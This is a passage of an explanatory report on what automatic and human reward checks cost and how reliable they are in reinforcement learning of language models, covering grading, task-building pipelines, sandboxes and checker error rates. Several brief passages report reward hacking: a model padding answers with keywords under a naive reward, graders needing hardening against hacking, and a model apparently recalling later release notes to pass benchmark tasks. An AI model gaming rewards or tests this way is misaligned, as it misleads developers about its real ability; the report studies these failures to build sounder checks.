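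Other experts in the same occupation graded the work by comparing and ranking unlabelled products. A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first time grading a given task took 109 minutes and cost $86 at median wages, while doing the task cost $361. The grading time works out to more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task, a much smaller gap than between solving a Sudoku and checking one. Grading a GRPO group of 16 attempts could cost as much as $1,376 (16 × $86), though a grader would probably get faster after the first few.

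OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that makes the same comparisons. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement, so neither figure is comparable with the 73% for InstructGPT's labelers.

The measure that puts the automated grader within five points of another expert is generous, because experts usually preferred the human's work. The four OpenAI models for which Patwardhan and colleagues give exact win rates won 12.5%, 29.1%, 35.2% and 39.0% of their comparisons. These rates imply that a program that always picked the human's product would have agreed with the experts about 71% of the time on those models, if ties are ignored. The published agreement figures also cover other companies' models, so this is not a direct comparison,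 but it shows that high agreement is possible without any ability to judge quality. That program would be useless as a reward, because it would give every attempt by the model being trained the same score. Anyone considering an automated grader for training should measure its agreement with experts on pairs of attempts by the same model.

The grader was also less reliable on the outputs of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The grader could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks for practical reasons. For example, it had no internet access, could run only Python and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

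A reward based on wins would also treat all losses alike, however bad the failure. When experts looked again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

A program can score some parts of this work. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When prompted to convert its files to images, inspect them and write checks for problems such as blank pages and cut-off text, it stopped producing the squares. The prompt also reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64% and raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. A developer could turn such checks into a reward for presentable files, but would still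 need experts to judge the contents.

### Extracting checkable points from reference answers

For open-ended requests, BLEU compares every word with the reference, including many that don't matter. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried to check only the important ones. Their method, RLVRR, prepares a set of checks for each prompt before training:

1. A language model lists the key points that a good answer should address.
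2. For each point, it picks out keywords of one or two words from a reference answer. These make up about 15% of the reference.
3. It writes three to six short Python functions that check the answer's style, such as its length and use of headings, and gives each a weight.

During training, a program finds the keywords in each attempt and compares their order with the order in the reference. For each key point:

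score = length of the longest keyword series in both texts ÷ length of the longer keyword list

The content reward is the average score over all key points. When there are several references, only the best match for each point counts. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Suppose the reference for one key point has the keywords "Meta", "2021" and "rebranding". An attempt that uses them once each in that order scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. An attempt that repeats the series three times scores 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler reward, the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the attempt. It would give both attempts full marks. With this reward, the model learned to pad its answers to fit in more keywords, and its average on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

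For the main experiments, they used 10,000 prompts and references written by GPT-4o-mini. The figures below are averages over the same five benchmarks of open-ended requests and instruction following:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
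| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a model judge and rubrics | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training with BLEU as the reward gave worse results than fine-tuning on the same references and left the Llama model slightly worse than before, although the BLEUBERI experiments of 2025 had more favourable results with BLEU. RLVRR scored highest for all three models. Jiang and colleagues call its lead over fine-tuning on ten times as much data substantial, but it was only 0.6 to 1.5 points on these averages.

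Preparing the keywords, the style checks and two extra references for all 10,000 prompts cost $21.36, or about a fifth of a cent per prompt. Compared with a random reward, scoring with this method added 0.7% to the time per training step, and using the reward model added 8.3%.

It is less certain that people would prefer the resulting answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs on three of the five benchmarks and helped judge a fourth. It comes from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, so it may favour the style of the references for reasons that human readers don't share. The average also mixes percentages with one score out of 10, so that score hardly affects it.

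The choice of keywords mattered less than the method's design suggests. The 3B model still averaged 27.0 when keywords were drawn at random from the reference, excluding common words such as "the". Much of the gain therefore seems to come from rewarding any resemblance to a good answer. The average also depended on which model wrote the references and prepared the checks, falling from 31.1 to 28.9 when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini. If the model being trained already writes better answers than the references, the reward would pull it towards weaker text.

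Keyword matching, like BLEU, also compares wording rather than meaning. The false sentence "Facebook did not become Meta in the 2021 rebranding" would get full marks for content because it contains all three keywords in the right order, while a correct answer in other words would get none. RLVRR is a better metric, but it doesn't check whether an answer is true.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on checkable tasks helps with other requests. When they trained the 3B model only on mathematics problems with an answer checker, its average on the open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6. A random reward raised it only to 11.0, so further training alone does not explain the gain. An even mix of mathematics and open-ended prompts, with RLVRR scoring the latter, raised the average to 30.7 and did as well on mathematics as training on mathematics alone. A finished chat model would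 probably improve less, because this model had received no instruction training and had more room for easy gains. Still, automatic checks can improve answers well beyond the 5% or 8% of messages that a program could score directly.

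## What automatic checks cost to build and run

Jiang and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per prompt to prepare their keyword checks. A programming task with working tests costs from a few cents to $20,000 to build, depending mostly on how much human work goes into it. Running the tests adds cost and delay.

### From a code change to a training task

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, holds a huge number of problems with known solutions. Users report a fault in a project by opening an issue. A programmer then proposes a fix in a pull request, often with a new test to show that the fault is gone, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that automatically turns these records into training tasks.

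Suppose users of a calendar library report that it crashes on 29 February, and a programmer fixes the fault and adds a test for that date. (The example is invented.) The pipeline would process the change in four steps:

1. It selects the pull request because the maintainers merged it, it resolved a single issue, it changed no more than 15 files and it included a test. It then separates the fix from the test.
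2. A language model reads the project's documentation and set-up files and writes a recipe for installing the other software that the library needs. The pipeline follows the recipe inside a container, an isolated package of software that runs the same way on different machines. If something goes wrong, the model reads the error messages and revises the recipe.
3. The pipeline adds the new test to the old code and runs it. The test should fail. After the pipeline applies the fix, the test must pass, and so must every other test in the pull request that passed before.
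4. The pipeline saves the working container and records the exact version of each piece of software, so that later updates don't break the task.

During training, the model receives the issue and the faulty code but not the programmer's fix. It edits the code, and the test results determine its reward.

This process filters out most changes. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests that were linked to issues. The first step left 153,400, and the whole pipeline produced 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original number. Installation was a major obstacle, as the language model found a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of repositories (projects' stored code and its history).

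A second version of the pipeline covers 20 programming languages. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, report how many pull requests were left after each filter:

| Filter | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| Repository is active and popular enough to be worth setting up | 583,809 |
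| Software installs, and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Three model judges all find the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Same results in three repeated runs | 32,079 |

The yield is 4.0% of the pull requests with both tests and issues, close to that of the first version. The second version saves money by working out the installation once per repository and reusing it for every task there. The language model's work cost 8.7 cents per repository, or about $1,900 in total. Building 583,809 containers took about 26,400 hours of machine time. If each build used four processor cores at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, that would add about $5,300. Together these costs come to 22 cents per finished task, not counting staff time, the model judges or storage. Each container takes up about 0.9 gigabytes.

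Giving the model more chances to install the software would raise the yield. In a trial on 103 repositories, the best set-up succeeded 27% of the time on the first try and 63% within ten tries. Dropping the requirement for a linked issue would raise the yield even more. The team released over 120,000 additional tasks in which a language model wrote the problem description from the pull request. However, in a sample of 509 such descriptions, 23% revealed some of the solution's implementation, though only 2.4% did so explicitly.

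Building a separate environment for each change costs much more. For *daVinci-Env* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues had several language-model agents write a container and grading script for each pull request, including new tests where the original ones missed something. The team processed about 572,000 pull requests on 64 machines in roughly two weeks, producing 45,320 environments for $891,000, or $19.66 each. They then spent another $576,000 having a model attempt each task four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. That left about 9,000 environments at a total cost of roughly $163 each, although the $576,000 also paid for successful attempts that the team used as training data.

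The extra spending may have been worthwhile. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on attempts at these tasks solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the original SWE-rebench tasks. At 72 billion parameters, the lead was only 2.6 points (66.0% against 63.4%). Fu and colleagues had more than twice as many environments to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

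### Inserting bugs into working code

A developer can install a project once and break it in many ways instead of searching for old bugs. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) did this with 128 Python projects and produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or 2.7 cents each. They kept a bug only if it made at least one of the project's existing tests fail.

The price leaves out some of the issue descriptions and all of the human labor. Yang and colleagues wrote descriptions for only about 10,000 of the bugs, and covering the rest at their average of 2.54 cents each would raise the total to about $2,400. One researcher also spent around 20 hours checking installations and writing programs to read the test results. Adding that labor at an assumed $100 an hour brings the price to about 9 cents per task. Tasks from the same project share a container, so the whole collection takes up only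 295 gigabytes.

The team compared four kinds of bug by training a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, on successful attempts to fix each kind. Dividing their cost per candidate by the share of candidates that broke a test gives the cost of a usable bug:

| How the bug is made | Candidates that break a test | Cost per usable bug | SWE-bench Verified after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | about 0 | 8.6% |
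| A language model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.7 cents | 5.7% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 11.2 cents | 8.8% |
| A language model undoes a real pull request | 33.8% | 16.4 cents | 9.2% |

Undoing real changes gave the best result, but the free bugs did about as well, given margins of error of 1.5 to 1.8 points. Bugs that a model inserted on request were cheap but clearly less useful. It is unknown whether the same ranking would hold for a much stronger model.

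Evidence is mixed on whether inserted bugs are realistic. A model trained on human difficulty ratings gave them average scores of 5.27 to 5.72, slightly above the 5.01 it gave to SWE-bench, but it matched the human ratings only 75.3% of the time. Differences in size suggest a larger gap, since the median SWE-smith bug involves 5 lines of code, while the median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines across 3 files. Fixing an inserted bug also only restores something that used to work, whereas many real pull requests add something new.

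A more recent method, from *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), which bases bugs on historical fixes, narrows the gap in size. Its bugs change 18.8 lines on average, compared with 14.3 in SWE-bench Verified. Each takes about 17,000 tokens to generate, which is up to four times as many as a simple request for a bug but less than half as many as the rewriting method needs.

### What laboratories pay for tasks

Laboratories also buy tasks from specialist companies, at much higher prices. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder had heard of $20,000, but such prices are rare and apply to especially complex software-engineering tasks. A task sold exclusively to one laboratory costs four to five times as much as one the seller can offer to several.

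For tasks that involve using an application, someone first has to build a copy of it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. A single replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the website replica costs $100 per task and the Slack replica costs $1,500, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Coding environments more often contain just one task.

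A $2,000 task costs thousands of times as much as one from an automatic pipeline, largely because people do more of the work. Software engineers build the environment. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers designing the tasks, writing the expected solutions, specifying how to grade attempts and sometimes grading them. At Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour and the estimated markup of 1.37, an hour of expert time costs about $152. At that rate, $200 would buy about 1.3 hours and $2,000 would buy about 13, which is enough to write and check a substantial task but not to rebuild it many times.

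Automatic checks often have to be rebuilt. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against reward hacking. The task also has to be hard enough to teach the model something without being impossible, and failed attempts don't show whether a task is impossible or just hard. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But a model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time. One remedy is a blind solve, in which a second expert tries the task without seeing the solution. If the expert succeeds, the task is possible, but the buyer has paid for the work twice.

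One founder called maintaining quality at scale "the number one bottleneck". Hiring more experts produces more tasks, but somebody still has to check each contractor's work. Checking the software is also a problem. A researcher at a laboratory complained that many website replicas are full of bugs and useless for training. A founder said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

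Automatic quality control can't yet replace these people. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict human judgements about SWE-bench tasks. It was 67% accurate on whether the tests were sound, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was 79% accurate on whether the issue was clear, about the same as always giving the more common answer.

### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

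Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, argues that laboratories should pay more per task because they spend so much on computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing that one task uses:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

A laboratory may use the same task in several research and production runs. With five uses, the total computing cost is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to save money on building a task that will use so much computing. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would be spending a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

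The estimate uses some generous inputs. Its figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt assumes another year of fivefold growth from the roughly 100,000 seen first-hand in 2025. At 100,000 tokens, the five runs would cost $480. The estimate also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues used 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts and 500,000 tokens, the five runs would cost $600.

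xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues use this price as the opportunity cost, since xAI could have sold the same computing instead. That is reasonable if there are customers for all of it, but the price includes xAI's margin, so the cash cost of training is probably lower.

Even if the $2,400 is right, a developer shouldn't necessarily spend a similar amount on the task. If a $100 task teaches the model as much as a $2,000 one, the computing costs the same either way and the extra $1,900 is wasted. A high computing bill makes it more important to test the quality of tasks before buying them, but price is a poor measure of that quality. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, so cheap methods were still useful for a leading open model. Mechanize also has an obvious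 interest in persuading laboratories to buy more expensive tasks.

### The price per scored attempt

The estimate does help with another calculation. Five runs with 64 attempts each make 320 attempts, over which a developer can spread the price of a task:

| Task | Price | Per attempt, one run (64) | Per attempt, five runs (320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bug, with description and labour | $0.09 | $0.001 | under $0.001 |
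| Environment built by Fu and colleagues | $19.66 | $0.31 | $0.06 |
| The same, after selection for difficulty | $163 | $2.55 | $0.51 |
| Purchased task, low price | $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| Purchased task, high price | $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| Purchased task, rare top price | $20,000 | $312.50 | $62.50 |

The figures in this paragraph are calculations. Having three raters compare two short summaries costs about $1.55 with the vendor's markup, or 78 cents per output. A purchased task therefore costs less per attempt than the raters if its price is $200, but eight times as much as the raters if its price is $2,000. The $200 task becomes cheaper than the raters after about 260 attempts, and the $2,000 task after about 2,600.

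But that comparison makes the purchased tasks look too expensive, because nobody can judge a long piece of programming in a minute. When work takes a long time to judge, even an expensive automatic check soon pays for itself. Sun and colleagues' verdicts on computer-use agents cost about $16 each at $20 an hour. At that price, a $2,000 task breaks even after 125 attempts, or two training runs. At $111 an hour, it would break even after 23 attempts.

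Five uses may be optimistic. One researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain might discard a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts, and a fast-improving model could reach that level during the first run. Website replicas probably last longer, since a developer can write new tasks for them. Mechanize's estimated computing cost of $7.50 per attempt doesn't affect the comparison, because the model has to produce the attempt no matter how it is scored.

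### When each check has a fee

Some checks cost money every time they run. A factual claim may need a web search, for instance, and search companies charge per request. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, estimated this cost for a project that trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims in its own answers. The obvious judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, for which Google charged $35 per thousand searches:

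32,768 attempts per step × 300 steps × $35 ÷ 1,000 = $344,064

This is only 3.5 cents per attempt, but the run needed nearly 10 million attempts. The bill would probably have been higher, because the estimate covers only one search per attempt and excludes both the charge for the model's own tokens and the attempts that the team would have scored and then discarded. It also assumes that searches take no time. But a more accurate judge might have trained the model equally well in fewer attempts.

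The team used a much cheaper reward instead. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and these numbers can carry information about whether a claim is likely to be true. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini label a set of examples with the help of web search, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict its labels from the numbers inside Gemma. During training, the probes scored attempts without any search. Collecting rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors, at $2.40 an hour each:

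12.43 × 128 × $2.40 = about $3,818

The probes were about 90 times cheaper to run, at roughly 0.04 cents per attempt. The $3,818 doesn't include Gemini's labels or training the probes, so a developer planning a short run would save much less. A probe is also limited to what Gemini judged and what Gemma already represents. As a search bill grows, it makes sense to use searches to train a cheaper reward, much as InstructGPT's developers used human comparisons to train a reward model.

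### How long proof checkers take

Formal proofs are quick to check once the software is ready. Proofs in Lean, a widely used proof language, usually rely on a large library called Mathlib, and loading it can take longer than checking the proof. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping the library loaded between proofs saved about 10 seconds per check.

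Published speeds can make each check look faster than it is, because many checks run at once. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compared two checking systems on 10,000 proofs. With 64 checks running in parallel, the systems averaged 0.164 and 0.179 seconds per proof. If all 64 were busy throughout, each check took 10 to 12 seconds. At that speed, about 80 parallel checks could keep up with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Larger projects use far more hardware. Kimina-Prover Preview had 640 processor cores for checking proofs during training, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used thousands for its search.

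Smaller checks take less time. Isabelle is another proof system, and *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) checks proofs in it one block at a time. The median request took 0.41 seconds with one worker. With 32 workers it took 0.52 seconds, but the server completed 24 times as many blocks per minute. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a Lean checking service, notes that requests arrive in bursts when the model finishes a batch of attempts. A developer therefore needs enough processors for the busiest moments.

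Proving that a program is correct can take longer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) allowed 30 seconds per check for Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and 90 seconds for Nagini, a tool that checks Python. Yet these checks didn't slow training of a 35-billion-parameter model. Each step took about an hour. More than half of that time went to updating the weights and about a third to generating attempts. The checks ran while the model was generating other attempts, and lowering the time limit didn't shorten a step.

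### Tests and sandboxes

Most tests for short programs finish quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), 95% took at most 1.3 seconds and 99% at most 3.7 seconds. But each attempt may need many tests, and training can stall while a few slow programs finish. *RollPacker* (2025) found that programs that hung until their time limit could raise scoring to nearly 22% of training time, even though they earned no reward. It therefore records how long correct programs take on each test and stops other programs soon after that point.

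*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scoring attempts as they arrive cut the time to check a batch of 1,024 programs from 1,172 seconds to 416. Checks are harder to speed up when the reward depends on how fast a program runs, because other work on the same machine can make efficient code look slow. The code-optimization project therefore moved its tests to a separate service with fixed resources, which added some delay to each call.

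An agent that works on a whole project needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands without affecting anything else. The agent's attempt usually takes much longer than the check. In *Dockerless* (2026), 7,680 attempts at software-engineering tasks took an average of 2,308 seconds, or about 38 minutes. Scoring each one took 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method, so the slowest method took 7.2% of the total time. At the same assumed 5 cents per core-hour, a four-core sandbox would cost about 14 cents for an attempt and the slowest check, including 1 cent for the check. For 320 attempts, that is about $44, which is small compared with the price of a purchased task but far more than the cost of inserting a bug.

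Checks can take a larger share of training time when developers run more of them. *Sandman* (2026), a study of a sandbox service in commercial use, traced the delays that held up training. Running the tests accounted for 8 to 11% of the time for a training step with one test suite and 38% with two. Finding a free sandbox for the tests took another 4.5 to 6.8% when the service started a new one each time, but only 1 to 2% when it kept some ready. Removing one of these delays wouldn't necessarily speed up training by the same percentage, because another delay may take its place.

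Starting a sandbox can also cause long delays. *RollArt* (2025) describes start-up delays of hundreds of seconds when many machines download containers at once. When environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took up 78% of the time spent generating attempts. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that light containers spent most of their time on set-up and the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated systems took longer to start. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) found that doing without containers can shorten preparation, but copying the project and its software still took up nearly half of the remaining preparation time.

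Some waiting is built into the software. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measured two common environments for agents that operate a computer and found that both pause for two seconds after every action, which adds more than three minutes to a 100-step attempt. Timing a few complete attempts before paying for a faster checker would show whether the checker is causing the delay.

### Checks that depend on events in the world

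If the reward depends on a laboratory experiment, training has to wait for the result, and extra hardware won't make a cell culture grow faster. Materials, equipment and laboratory space also cost money. Kourabi and Patel report that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. OpenAI has already connected GPT-5 to a laboratory in this way. The model proposed changes to an experimental procedure, simple robots carried out the work, and the model received the results and tried again.

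Training a model takes far more experiments than improving one procedure. If each experiment cost $500 and took a day, which is within the range that Kourabi and Patel give, a training step with 512 attempts, the size used for R1-Zero, would cost $256,000. Three hundred steps would cost $76.8 million and take 300 days, even if the laboratory could run all 512 experiments in each step at once. Search fees for the same number of attempts would be about $5,400, at 3.5 cents per attempt.

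Checking a forecast may cost almost nothing, but a forecast of next year's inflation takes a year to settle. A developer can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known, provided the model's training data ends before those answers became known. Otherwise the model may be remembering the answer instead of predicting it. This shortcut isn't available for a new experiment whose result nobody has recorded.

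Laboratories can instead test proposals in simulations first and run physical experiments only on the most promising ones. In the example, running one proposal in 50 would cut the cost to about $5,000 per step, or $1.5 million for the whole run. The run would still take 300 days unless training continued on the simulated results during the experiments. Kourabi and Patel also suggest rewarding individual steps according to a rubric, which gives the model feedback sooner. Both methods replace the real outcome with a prediction of it, so the developer still needs some experiments to measure how often the prediction is wrong.

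## Testing an automatic check before training on it

Answer checkers and unit tests make mistakes, as simulated experiments do. Audits have found both false passes and false fails in tasks that experts had already reviewed. A developer can estimate both error rates before training by having people mark a few hundred attempts.

### Measuring false passes and false fails

The false pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts, and the false fail rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. To measure these rates, somebody has to decide which attempts are correct without seeing the check's results.

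It is best to sample passes and fails separately, because a random sample may contain very few of one or the other. In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 attempts and the check passes 3,000. Experts mark 200 of the passes and find 10 wrong, then mark 200 of the fails and find 8 right. Scaled up to all 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | 2,850 | 280 |
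| Wrong attempts | 150 | 6,720 |

The false pass rate is 150 ÷ 6,870 = 2.2%, and the false fail rate is 280 ÷ 3,130 = 8.9%. Both figures are rough estimates. The experts found only 8 right attempts among the fails, so the actual false fail rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. Even finding no errors in a sample of 100 would only show that the error rate is probably below 3%.

With these rates, a right attempt earns an average reward of 0.91 and a wrong one earns 0.02. The difference is the reward gap:

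reward gap = 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

Here it is 0.89. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random errors shrink the training signal in proportion to this gap. At a gap of 0, right and wrong attempts earn the same on average, so the reward teaches the model nothing about which is which. Below 0, training favours wrong attempts. (The proportion is exact for methods that only subtract the group's mean reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal again.)

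False passes seem to do more harm than false fails, even when the gap is the same. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model scored 20.8 when trained with a perfect check. When trained with a check that had a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 if most were false passes.

### When right attempts are rare

On hard tasks, a check with a large reward gap can still reward many wrong attempts. Suppose the model solves a task 2% of the time, and the check accepts 2% of wrong attempts but never rejects a right one. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right and 9,800 are wrong. The check accepts all 200 right attempts and 196 of the wrong ones, so about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the gap is 0.98.

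In general, if s is the model's true success rate:

wrong share of rewarded attempts = false pass rate × (1 − s) ÷ [false pass rate × (1 − s) + (1 − false fail rate) × s]

| Model's true success rate | Wrong share of rewarded attempts, with 2% false passes and no false fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 80% |

If the false passes are random, training still moves in the right direction on average, because right attempts are always rewarded and wrong ones are rewarded only 1 time in 50. But GRPO gives rare passes a lot of weight. The advantage of a single pass among 15 fails works out to +3.9, compared with +1.7 in the earlier example with four passes. On a task with a 2% success rate, that single pass is about as likely to be wrong as right. Cutting the false pass rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the share of passes that are wrong from 49% to 9%,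 so a tighter check helps most on the hardest tasks.

Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees screen out impossible tasks by requiring at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. False passes weaken this rule too, because they can let through an impossible task, on which every reward in training would be a mistake. With a 2% false pass rate, an impossible task would get through about 73% of the time with 64 attempts and 92% with 128.

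### Errors in mathematics checkers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of widely used answer checkers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and had models write two answers to each question. GPT-4o then marked all 8,000 answers against the reference answers. Two people independently marked a separate selection of 1,000 answers, some to science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.93).

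When three rule-based checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, over 99% of the answers they passed were right. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. One checker rejected more than half of the right answers to general science questions. Wrong rejections also became more common as models improved, because better models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated to write.

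A figure like 99% depends on how often the model is right. If the model was right half the time, these checkers had a false pass rate of at most 0.9% and a reward gap of about 0.85. By simple arithmetic, the same checkers could give a third of their rewards to wrong answers on problems that a model solves only 2% of the time.

Most false fails come from differences in wording or notation. *TinyV* (2025) traces them mainly to ordinary language in the model's answer or the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers examined in that study were right. This is compatible with a false fail rate of only 14%. If a model gets 80% of its answers right and the checker rejects 14% of those, along with all the wrong answers, then 36% of the rejected answers are right.

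A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. An audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. One configuration also accepted answers that were wrong by 1 whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Developers therefore have to test a checker with the exact settings they will use in training.

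Model judges recognise more ways of writing an answer, but they can also accept many wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on 500 problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672 where the answer key had the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

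These counts show that the judge was nearly useless as a reward. Its gap depends on how many of the 500 answers were right, which can't be worked out from the counts. But even the most favourable number, 205 right answers, gives a gap of only 0.04, with a false fail rate of 81 ÷ 205 = 39.5% and a false pass rate of 168 ÷ 295 = 56.9%.

Other model judges do much better. Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first, then asked a model about only the answers the checker had rejected. This raised the share of right answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right.

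### Audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks

Benchmarks receive more scrutiny than most training tasks, so their faults are a warning for anyone who builds tasks the same way. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, first in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and released the corrections in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

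| Benchmark | How the reviewers chose tasks | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks that an automatic filter flagged | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% of all 731 broken by the first method, 34.1% by the second |
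| FrontierMath | Review of the benchmark's problems | AI-assisted review, then people | Errors in 42% of problems |

OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the full set. That is a minimum, since this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The SWE-bench Pro figures are shares of the whole benchmark, but they could also be too low, because the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

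FrontierMath's 42% covers errors of any kind, some of which may not have changed the answer. In May 2026, before the human review was complete, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified cause false fails. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. For one task, the tests covered three faults that the original programmer had fixed together, but the description mentioned only one.

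If tests like these reject every attempt, the developer only wastes computation. A worse outcome is that one attempt happens to guess the hidden name, because it then gets +3.9 while 15 others that may be just as good get −0.26 each. Training then rewards the model for guessing or remembering what the original programmer wrote. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to details from the software's later release notes.

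Some SWE-bench Pro tests also checked too little and could accept an incomplete fix. The engineers picked this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review picked it in 4.1%. Automatic review may therefore be better at finding false fails, which leave a record of rejected attempts, than false passes.

### Passing tests and acceptable code

Code can pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

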